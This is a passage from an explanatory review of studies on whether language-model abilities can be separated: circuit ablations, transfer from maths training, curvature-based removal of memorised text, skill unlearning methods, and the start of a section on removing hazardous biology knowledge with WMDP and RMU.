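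*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct example in language models. The study searched for attention heads whose removal made a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It aimed to reproduce both Broca's aphasia, in which speech is broken and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. It asked the models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and used a classifier trained mainly on real patients' speech to judge the results.

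The best method produced the intended disorder in 38 of 42 attempts across seven models. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. But the sets of heads that produced different disorders overlapped significantly, so specific damage doesn't require completely separate circuits, even within language. The search selected heads for their effect on the output, so it shows that such lesions exist, but not that random damage would usually be so specific.

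#### Backup parts and several valid circuits

Ablation can also miss parts that two abilities share. Hanna and colleagues point to earlier evidence of self-repair, in which components that seemed unimportant take over when researchers disable a task's circuit. In the name puzzle, for instance, backup heads copy the right name once the usual mover heads are disabled.

Suppose A = x, B is the larger of x and y, and x and y are both 1. Switching off x removes A but leaves B unchanged, so B seems not to use x. Switching off y alone also leaves B unchanged. Only switching off both shows that B depends on them.

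The example also has two equally good circuits for B, because either x or y alone produces the full score. B's overlap with A is 1 if the search returns x and 0 if it returns y, so a low overlap may reflect which of several circuits a method happened to find. Hanna and colleagues consider this a possible reason why the circuit for one formal task can partly perform another when the two share so few connections. They note that having several sufficient circuits also counts against separate modules for each task, if a module must be necessary for its task as well as sufficient.

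Circuit studies have some advantages over studies of stroke patients. Researchers can choose exactly which components to disable, while a stroke damages whatever lies in one region. They can also repeat the experiment many times, so their conclusions don't depend on a few unusual patients. Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks and found a similar pattern in all six models. Researchers can also keep a circuit intact and disable everything else, as Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues did, which no neurologist can do to a patient.

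Backup components are harder to rule out. Researchers would have to disable a circuit, find the components that take over, and disable those too. They could also search for circuits several times, using different methods or examples, and report the range of overlaps. If language and reasoning remained separate across all the circuits that work, this would be much stronger evidence that they use different mechanisms than low overlap between one circuit for each.

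### One word is not a chain of reasoning

In their main experiments, all three studies test at most the next few words the model produces, and often just one. Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of the answer, so when a model spells out "two times one plus three", the score depends only on "two". Han and colleagues look for neurons only at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, so they may miss neurons that contributed earlier, while the model was processing the question.

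Attribution patching compares paired versions of a question, so the circuits also tend to leave out anything both versions need equally, such as recognising the words or following the grammar. This makes it easier to isolate what is specific to physics or arithmetic, but two reasoning tasks could depend on the same language processing without either circuit including it.

A long solution to a maths or physics problem mixes these abilities. The model has to write each step in readable language, keep track of what it has established, and read its own text to continue. An error in any of these can spoil the final answer. Even small effects between domains could add up. If disturbing some neurons lowers the chance of getting each step right from 100% to 97%, the chance of getting all 20 steps of a solution right falls to 54%, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

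Han and colleagues give one example of a longer answer, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This double dissociation is striking, but it comes from one question to one model, and the explanation is short. A proper test would apply the same ablations to hundreds of problems with long solutions, and score the language, individual steps and final answers separately.

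## Training on mathematics alone

Researchers often use mathematics to test transfer. It is a popular subject for reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answers, and developers want to know whether a model that gets better at maths also gets better at anything else.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning, using 12 benchmarks in three groups of four. The first group covers maths. The second covers other reasoning, namely programming, graduate-level science, planning and exams for health workers. The third, which needs little reasoning, tests answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting invented facts and common sense about time.

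To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. They compute the relative gain on each benchmark, which is the change in score divided by the score before training, and average it within each group. The index for a group is then

100 × average relative gain in that group / average relative gain in maths.

If maths scores rise by 50% on average and other reasoning scores by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 20. When maths scores rise, a negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks.

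The main comparison covers nine models trained on demonstrations and five trained by reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained on demonstrations had a negative index, from −3 to −166, while four of the five trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, 13 of the 14 models had a positive index.

These models also differ in size, starting point and training data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. The fifth reinforcement learning model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of 15.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.8 for the remaining tasks. LIMO-32B, which is the same size but learned from demonstrations, had almost the same indices, 16.8 and −6.7.

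### The same problems, different methods

To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. The first was trained with reinforcement learning. The second imitated correct solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote with a long chain of reasoning, and the third imitated correct solutions it wrote without one.

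| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Demonstrations with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Demonstrations without it | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Two of the averages for other reasoning differ from the paper's because the paper's averages do not match its individual scores. The paper gives an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning, but its four scores average 51.0.

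The index for other reasoning depends heavily on the planning test. The base model scored 10.7 on it, so the rise to 65.4 under reinforcement learning counts as a relative gain of 511%, while the rise in science from 42.6 to 57.7 counts as 35%. The published indices are 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for long demonstrations, but calculating them from the individual scores gives about 84 and 86, which reverses the order. Without the planning test, the indices would be about 15 and just below 0. Much of the remaining difference comes from programming, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 and long demonstrations lowered it to 21.9.

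The index is also unstable when maths scores barely improve, because the gain in maths is its denominator. Demonstrations without long reasoning raised the maths average by less than 5 points, and their indices were 741.5 for other reasoning and −250.2 for the tasks that need little reasoning. Long demonstrations lowered scores on those last tasks more, yet their index there was only −41.2. It is safer to compare the changes in the scores themselves.

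Training on demonstrations seems to do damage partly by making the model write in the style of a maths solution even when the request has nothing to do with maths. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning made 14 word choices that the base model would have ranked differently. A model trained on demonstrations made 158, including words typical of checking a proof, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

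Huan and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning preserves the model's internal representations better than training on long demonstrations does. On maths, the model's average internal activity moved less than half as far with reinforcement learning. On the tasks that need little reasoning, it moved almost the same distance under both methods (36.9 against 38.2), yet one model gained 7.5 points and the other lost 24.6. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the difference in scores.

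Other experiments broadly support the contrast between reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the two methods on identical data in two smaller Qwen models. Reinforcement learning generalised well, while training on demonstrations sometimes weakened the model's general abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on maths does less damage than demonstrations, but finds only limited gains outside maths.

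### Five kinds of maths training

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of training data, using both published models and models trained for the study. Its general reasoning benchmarks include logic puzzles, science questions, common sense and programming.

| Kind of training | Models | General reasoning scores |
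|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on maths text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 rose |
| | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 rose |
| Questions and answers from maths, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 rose, 3 fell |
| Short worked solutions | Two versions of Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 rose and 6 fell in each |
| Long solutions that check themselves | LIMO | 6 of 6 rose |
| | s1.1 | 5 of 6 rose |
| Reinforcement learning | Four Qwen2.5 models | 13 of 16 rose, 2 fell |

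The table is only a rough ranking because some of these changes are a fraction of a point and the starting models differ from row to row. The study's text gives seven and eight falls for the short solutions, but its results show six for each model.

A better comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only the answers. The model s1.1 was trained on 1,000 questions, mostly in maths, with long answers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write shorter versions of the answers, averaging about 419 tokens, and trained the same starting model on those. On a benchmark of logical reading questions, the starting model scored 65.4. Training on the long answers raised this to 73.9, and training on the short ones lowered it to 59.6. On logic grid puzzles, the starting model scored 26.4, compared with 37.0 after training on the long answers and 21.1 after training on the short ones.

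The same questions therefore produced positive or negative transfer depending on how the answers were written. The one exception was science, where the short answers raised the score from 50.0 to 53.5. Length itself may not be the cause, because shortening an answer probably also removes the steps that check the work.

### The same problems, different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, and that its effects depend on the starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model from Google, on 48,000 of the maths problems that Huan's group had collected. On 8 of 14 benchmarks outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse.

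| Benchmark | Change in Qwen | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Competitive programming | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Questions about a passage | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Some of the eight opposite results are small. For example, Qwen gained 0.9 points on the exams for health workers and Gemma lost 0.5. Gemma also improved much less in maths, so it had less to transfer. The two models differ in how much training they had already received, not only in family. But Gemma got worse at planning, where a developer who had seen only the Qwen results would have expected it to improve.

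Two studies trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on nearly the same problems and got opposite results. Huan and colleagues report small gains from reinforcement learning in following instructions (69.2 to 70.0) and spotting invented facts (35.7 to 40.7). In the later study, instruction following fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and spotting invented facts from 35.8 to 29.1. The later training ran for 200 steps instead of 140, and the set-ups differed in other ways. The extra training may have done harm, or these scores may vary a good deal from run to run.

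Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on 40,000 demonstrations by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen on ten, so demonstrations still did more damage overall. But Qwen's science score rose to 56.1 after training on demonstrations, compared with 47.3 after reinforcement learning on maths. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher came from the same family and solved problems in a similar way.

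### Fewer strategies for each problem

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks in maths, science and programming, and collected 16 answers per question from each version. Another language model described the strategy behind each answer, then grouped answers with the same strategy without being shown which version had written them. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% interval for the change, −0.78 to −0.38).

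One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that lie at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight used binary search, six compared every pair, and two worked through the numbers in order of size. After training, all 16 answers used binary search.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of a new skill, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

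#### A model of strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. A strategy is valid on some problems and not on others, and training on a problem makes its valid strategies more likely. How far this carries over to a new problem depends on how similar the model's internal features are for the two problems:

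overlap = (features of new problem · features of training problem) / |features of training problem|².

This overlap has much the same role as the inner product of gradients in the three-weight model. With one training problem, each strategy's probability on the new problem becomes proportional to

old probability × (factor by which its probability changed on the training problem)^overlap.

With many training problems, there is one such factor for each.

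Suppose the base model chooses among three strategies on a new task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that training on one problem has multiplied the probability of each of the first two strategies on that problem by 1.2 and that of the third by 0.2. If the overlap is 1, the probabilities on the new task become 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04. If the overlap is 0.5, they become about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09. If the overlap is 0, they do not change.

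A strategy's support is the sum of the new task's overlaps with the training problems on which the strategy is valid. With enough training, the strategies with the most support keep their relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all the others fall to 0. If the first two strategies tie for the most support, their probabilities rise from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the third strategy's probability falls to 0.

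| Valid on the new task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First strategy only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Second only | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Third only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Overlap determines what carries over. The training and the overlap are the same in every row, so whether what carries over helps depends on which strategies the new task needs. In the last row, success falls even though one of the favoured strategies works.

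The model also suggests why demonstrations can do more damage. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, while a demonstration teaches only the one the teacher used. If the teacher always used the first strategy, the trained model would use only that one on the new task. If only the second strategy works there, success would fall from 0.3 to 0 instead of rising to 0.375.

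#### What the example assumes

The example assumes ideal execution, so a valid strategy always succeeds. It also assumes that the features of different training problems are orthogonal, although the proof extends to linearly independent features. The features and the list of strategies stay fixed, whereas training a real network also changes its features.

Another assumption is that regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the base model, becomes very small without reaching zero. The surviving strategies keep their relative probabilities only under this assumption. With no penalty, training keeps only the valid strategies that had the highest probability at the start. If the first strategy started with a higher probability than the second, success on a task that needs the second would again fall to 0. This matters in practice because Huan and colleagues trained without the penalty.

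The model fits the pattern of gains and losses, but nobody has measured the overlaps and valid strategies for a real benchmark and used them to predict its score in advance. The model shows that choosing differently among existing strategies could produce both transfer and forgetting, though Qwen and Gemma may also have changed in other ways.

### What a gain may consist of

The Transferability Index does not distinguish between possible reasons for a higher score outside maths. The model may have learned a new skill, it may use an existing skill more often, or it may write longer or better formatted answers.

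#### Existing skills

Repeated sampling can reveal skills that the base model already has but rarely uses. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try is almost certain to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, maths training raised the share of MATH500 problems that Qwen solved in one try from 73.0% to 87.1%. The share solved at least once in 1,024 tries fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. The base model could already reach the right answer to nearly all of these problems, though it may have guessed some of them. Training mostly made the model reach those answers more often.

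On BoxNet, a task from a public collection of reasoning exercises, success in one try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Gains on both measures look more like a new skill, but they could also occur without a new strategy. For example, if training raised the chance of solving a problem in one try from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries would rise from 10% to 64%.

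#### Longer answers

Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO, which was trained on only 817 maths problems, wrote much longer answers on other subjects too. On logic grid puzzles, its average answer length grew from 683 to 2,710 tokens and its score rose by 18.1 points. On a programming test, where its answer length grew only from 173 to 228 tokens, its score rose by 1.2 points.

However, longer answers don't always help, and some models improve without them. On questions about what a program would output, s1.1's answers became 14 times as long, but its score fell by 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on logical reading questions from 54.8 to 63.9, with almost no change in the length of its answers.

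#### Answer format

Format can matter even more than length. Li and colleagues trained an instruct model on logic puzzles using one prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The trained model scored 73.2 on a maths benchmark with that template and 1.8 with the standard template for Qwen models. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the difference doesn't reflect how much maths it had learned.

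Scores below chance are another warning sign. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, maths training raised a model's score on a science benchmark from 10.7% to 19.6%. Each question has four options, so a model that always picked one at random would score about 25%. The entire gain could come from the model answering in a usable form more often.

Apparent forgetting can have the same cause. After training on demonstrations, both models in the study by Cheng and colleagues scored 0.0 on a yes-or-no test of spotting invented facts. A model that could no longer spot them would still get some right by chance, so these models probably gave no answers that the scoring program could read. In another case, after reinforcement learning, Qwen made a correct request to a software tool but failed the question because it then invented further steps and repeated the request.

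The large gain in planning that Huan and colleagues found is doubtful for a similar reason. They measured the base model at 10.7, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3 on the same benchmark. The trained models in the two studies scored almost the same, 65.4 and 66.1. Most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues found therefore probably comes from how they tested the base model. A fairer test of transfer would give the base model a few examples of the required format, then count only what training adds to that score.

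### Between maths and code

Maths and programming scores tend to rise together across models, but training on one can still harm the other. Li and colleagues trained in both directions, and the results for their base model appeared earlier. The instruct model did better, especially with code training:

| Starting model | Change in programming after maths training (two datasets) | Change in maths after code training |
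|---|---|---|
| Base | −6.9 and −37.9 | −5.6 |
| Instruct | −7.1 and −2.3 | +3.0 |

In the instruct model, training on code helped maths, but training on maths hurt code. In other cases, training on maths can improve coding. Reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a programming benchmark by 10.9 points in the study by Huan and colleagues and by 5.9 in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

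The evidence that code can help maths is somewhat stronger. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 maths problems and trained Qwen for the same number of steps. It scored 46.2 on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 33.1 after training on maths alone, and its other three maths scores were also higher. But the training method matters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that maths performance dropped substantially when models that had trained on maths then learned code from demonstrations, with all their weights free to change.

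The order of training can also determine whether maths helps or harms. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, which brought its science score to 38.3%. Training it on maths afterwards cut that score to 25.4%. When the model was trained on maths first and science second, its science score was 40.8%. Maths training after science seems to have overwritten some of what the model had learned about answering science questions, but maths training before science did no harm and may have helped slightly.

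Training on maths and code together can avoid the loss. When Li and colleagues trained their base model on maths alone, using both maths datasets, its programming average fell from 67.5 to 64.2. When they mixed in code, it rose to 75.1, slightly higher than with code alone, and the maths average was almost the same as with maths alone (47.2 against 47.5). The loss therefore came from training on maths without code, and the model had room to improve at both.

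## Removing memorised text and losing arithmetic

Language models can recite some of the text they trained on. Given just the start of the first chapter's heading, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, according to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. A developer may want to remove this ability to protect copyright or privacy. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppressed most recitation in a smaller open model, but the model also lost about a third of its score in maths. Nobody would have predicted this from the names of the two capabilities. (The lead author also led the study of the name and colour puzzles.)

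### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Training leaves a model's weights near a low point of the loss. Moving the weights away from that point raises the loss, and curvature measures how fast it rises in a given direction:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance².

Moving 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01. With a curvature of 50, the same move raises it by 0.25.

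Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised text has very high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights can ruin exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many texts, so they remove memorised text by removing the least curved directions rather than the most curved.

Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 texts. One direction in its weights helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is also 2. Another direction serves only to recite one text. It has a curvature of 50 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.05, which is almost flat. Averaging therefore tends to rank directions that help with many texts above those that help with only one, and nobody has to label which texts the model has memorised.

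### Keeping the curved directions

A weight matrix turns the activity entering part of a model into the activity leaving it. Merullo and colleagues split each matrix W into components. Each component links an input pattern v_j to an output pattern u_i, and its strength is

C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

Computing the exact curvature of a large model is impractical, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. It estimates a component's curvature as λ_i × μ_j, where μ_j is the average squared activity along the input pattern and λ_i is the average squared gradient along the output pattern. The edit keeps the components with the highest products and deletes the rest:

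new W = sum of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ over the components it keeps.

If λ is 4 or 1 and μ is 3 or 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total curvature means keeping the first component and deleting the other three.

The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text, then edited two matrices in each of three MLP blocks in OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. The edit kept 60% of the curvature. They needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

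They also tried the edit on an image classifier. To control what it memorised, they gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier reproduced 81.6% of these labels. Afterwards it reproduced 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### What the language model lost

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave OLMo-2 the first 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit lowered its success from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a set of famous quotations that they had not used to tune the edit, success fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

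Other capabilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

These shares can understate the damage on multiple-choice tests. The model's score on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The model's margin over guessing fell by more than half, from 13.4 points to 5.8. Its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Business, chemistry and physics, which often require calculation, lost between 3.7 and 5.7 points, while law, history and philosophy lost less than 2.

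The model's written solutions suggest that the damage was specific to calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps and the same final addition, but gave the answer as 220. Some of its other solutions changed more. Its score on the whole test, a set of school word problems called GSM8K, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%.

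The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy barely changed on the largest cities of countries but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. One would expect this if the edit deletes directions that few texts use, but the researchers ranked the facts by an approximate measure of frequency, using data from an earlier OLMo model.

### Why arithmetic suffered

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so it could in principle store the sum of every pair. Or it may calculate the answers using precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. In both cases, the directions that support arithmetic would look flat on average, so the edit would delete them.

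The researchers say they can only speculate about which explanation is right, and they cite work that supports each. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of narrow rules of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more sophisticated method based on trigonometry. One test would be to compare sums that appear often in the training data with equally difficult sums that rarely appear. If the model memorises each sum separately, the common ones should survive better, as common facts did. If it uses the same mechanism for all sums, frequency should matter less.

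#### Is the edit just blunt?

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. Arithmetic may have been the first ability to show general damage to the model. But general damage doesn't explain why logical reasoning survived, or why another method, BalancedSubnet, did much less harm to arithmetic while raising perplexity slightly more, to 23.6.

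BalancedSubnet searches for individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorised passages but stays low on other text.

| Test | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation of quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| School word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
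| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| Judging claims about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

BalancedSubnet mostly spared arithmetic but did more damage to adjective order and sports knowledge, so which abilities suffer depends on the method as well as on what it removes. BalancedSubnet also left most of the quotations intact, so this isn't evidence that a method can remove recitation this broadly and still spare arithmetic. The removal wasn't clean either, because the model often responded to a memorised passage by repeating the word "measure".

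Measurements from before the edit are further evidence that the damage to arithmetic was not accidental. In the edited layers, simple sums activated the flattest components, relative to the most curved ones, more strongly than ordinary text did. Memorised passages activated the flattest components about 1.6 times as strongly as did questions from a science test that the edit barely affected.

The edit could also be imprecise because it deletes every component below a curvature threshold, whether or not any memorised text uses it. Suppose that w1 supports grammar, w2 the recitation of one text, and w3 arithmetic. Both w2 and w3 have low curvature on average, so the edit sets both to 0. The model then loses recitation and arithmetic even though they share no weights, and setting only w2 to 0 would have spared arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues show that recitation and arithmetic both depend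 on low-curvature components, but not that they depend on the same ones.

The edit may not have fully removed the memorised text either. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of the model's verbatim recitations rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that some would return with further training.

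### Methods that aim at one skill

Other methods start with examples of the skill to remove. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) switches off neurons that are more active on code than on other text. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) either changes neurons' activity while the model runs or blocks the model's answer. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trains a small set of weight changes that make the model worse at choosing right answers over wrong ones.

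| Method | Models | Skill | Amount removed | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | OPT-6.7B | Code | About 80% of accuracy | About 20% of accuracy on general text |
| Blocking answers | Four, 2–70 billion weights | Maths, Python or one language | Over 80% of the score in most cases | Under 10% in most cases |
| SCALPEL | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Maths | Score fell from 100% to 0% | None on average across 24 tasks |

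These results are hard to compare because each study measures something different. Pochinkov and Schoots measure how often the model correctly predicts the next token of existing code, which is much easier than writing a program that works.

#### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots score each neuron by dividing its average absolute activity on code by its average absolute activity on general text. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores 3. They switch off the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measure the rest again, and repeat. Remeasuring helps them catch backup neurons, which take over when others are switched off.

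Removing about 35% of accuracy on code reduced accuracy on general text by 5%, and removing about 80% reduced it by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Code ability was also easier to remove selectively from some models than from others. In OPT-1.3B, the drop in performance on code exceeded the drop on general text by up to 59.6 points, compared with 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Unlike Pythia, OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots think that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the two models also differ in other ways.

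#### Adjusting neurons and blocking answers

Li and colleagues tried selective pruning on maths and Python coding. They could remove maths and keep coding, but when they tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of its neurons. They attribute this to neurons that both skills use. But losing so few neurons probably broke something that all of the model's output depends on, so the failure is weak evidence about maths and coding in particular.

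Their own methods did better on the same task. One of them, Neuron Adjust, records each neuron's average value and standard deviation on code and on maths. If a neuron's current value v looks more typical of code, the method usually replaces it with

maths average − maths deviation × (v − code average) / code deviation.

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on maths, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the code average, so Neuron Adjust changes it to −0.5, one standard deviation below the maths average. The neuron remains available for maths, whereas pruning would have removed it from both skills. The method was less selective with languages. Making Llama-3-8B forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also worsened its performance in at least one other language.

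Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a layer together. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box reaching between 15 and 20 standard deviations from the average maths question contained nearly all the maths questions and none of the coding questions. Whenever the model's activity falls inside the box, the method replaces the answer with an error message.

The method suppresses the skill, since the weights stay the same and the skill returns when someone turns the method off. The good results show that the model represents maths and coding questions differently, but not that it solves them with different parts. A separate program that recognised maths questions and blocked them from reaching the model could produce the same scores.

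#### SCALPEL

Fu and colleagues change the weights, but only in a few directions. They add a rank-2 matrix to each of the main weight matrices, so each change can respond to only two patterns in the input. They train these additions to reduce the model's preference for right answers, with a penalty for changing the model's activity on ordinary text.

On maths, the share of questions for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 100% to 0%, while its average score on the 24 tasks rose slightly, from 49.7% to 51.6%. Each maths question compares one right answer with one wrong answer, so a model that had lost the skill should score about 50%. To prefer the wrong answer every time, the model probably still had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

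The training objective may explain the reversal. Fu and colleagues want to make the two answers equally likely, but the loss they give is

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer),

which continues to fall after the wrong answer becomes the more likely one. In the three-weight model, setting w1 to −1 likewise brought A's score to 0 by cancelling w2's contribution, without removing it. Logical reasoning is a more convincing case, because its score fell from 93.9% to 51.5%, close to chance. Each test had only about 20 to 40 questions, however, so all of these scores are imprecise.

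An average over 24 tasks can also hide serious damage to one of them. A 24-point drop on a single task would lower the average by only 1 point. Removing some skills did lower the average substantially. When common sense reasoning was removed from the same model, the average fell by 11.8 points.

### What a failed removal shows

Two capabilities are inseparable under some class of edits only if every edit in that class that removes one also damages the other, so a single failed edit can't establish inseparability. For example, selective pruning failed to separate coding from maths, but other methods that Li and colleagues tried on the same models suggested that the two were separable.

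A failed edit sets an upper limit on how much performance must be lost to remove memorised text, and a better method can lower that limit. The curvature edit lowered the score on school word problems by 22.8 points. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of the training passages nearly as much but lowered the score by only 6.5 points, so removing those passages didn't require most of the larger loss. The results include no less damaging method for the quotations, so removing recitation broadly enough to cover them could require a loss of anywhere from nothing to the full 22.8 points.

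Damage to a capability is more informative when the method includes a safeguard for that capability. The curvature edit had no specific safeguard for arithmetic, so a fairer test would add more sums to the text used to estimate curvature. If a direction has a curvature of 20 on sums and 0 on everything else, its average is 0.2 when sums make up 1% of the text and 4 when they make up 20%, so the edit would be more likely to keep that direction with the added sums. If recitation still fell and arithmetic survived, the damage in the original experiment would have come from the choice of text.

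If arithmetic still suffered, researchers could try methods that protect it directly, at several strengths and in several models. Repeated failures would make it more plausible that arithmetic and memorised text are inseparable, but only for the kinds of edit tried.

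## Removing biology knowledge while keeping the rest

The curvature edit damaged arithmetic by accident. When developers remove dangerous biology knowledge, they can anticipate damage to other knowledge, because facts that might help someone build a weapon overlap with virology, medicine and school biology. They need to know how much of those subjects a model has to lose along with the dangerous part. Researchers have tried removing the knowledge from trained models, leaving it out of the training text, and confining it to a few weights that they can later switch off.

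### A test and a method from 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a way to remove that knowledge from models. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its 1,273 biology questions cover facts that are related to biological threats but are themselves harmless. A low score suggests that a model also lacks the dangerous facts, but doesn't prove it.

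The removal method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), is the one mentioned earlier that steers a model's internal activity on biology text in random directions. It uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and adjusts the weights to reduce

(distance from a random target on text to forget)² + c × (distance from the original activity on text to retain)².

The first term scrambles what the model computes when it reads about biology. The second term limits changes to what it computes on other text, and a larger c limits them more. RMU measures both distances at one layer and changes only the MLP weights of that layer and a few layers near it.

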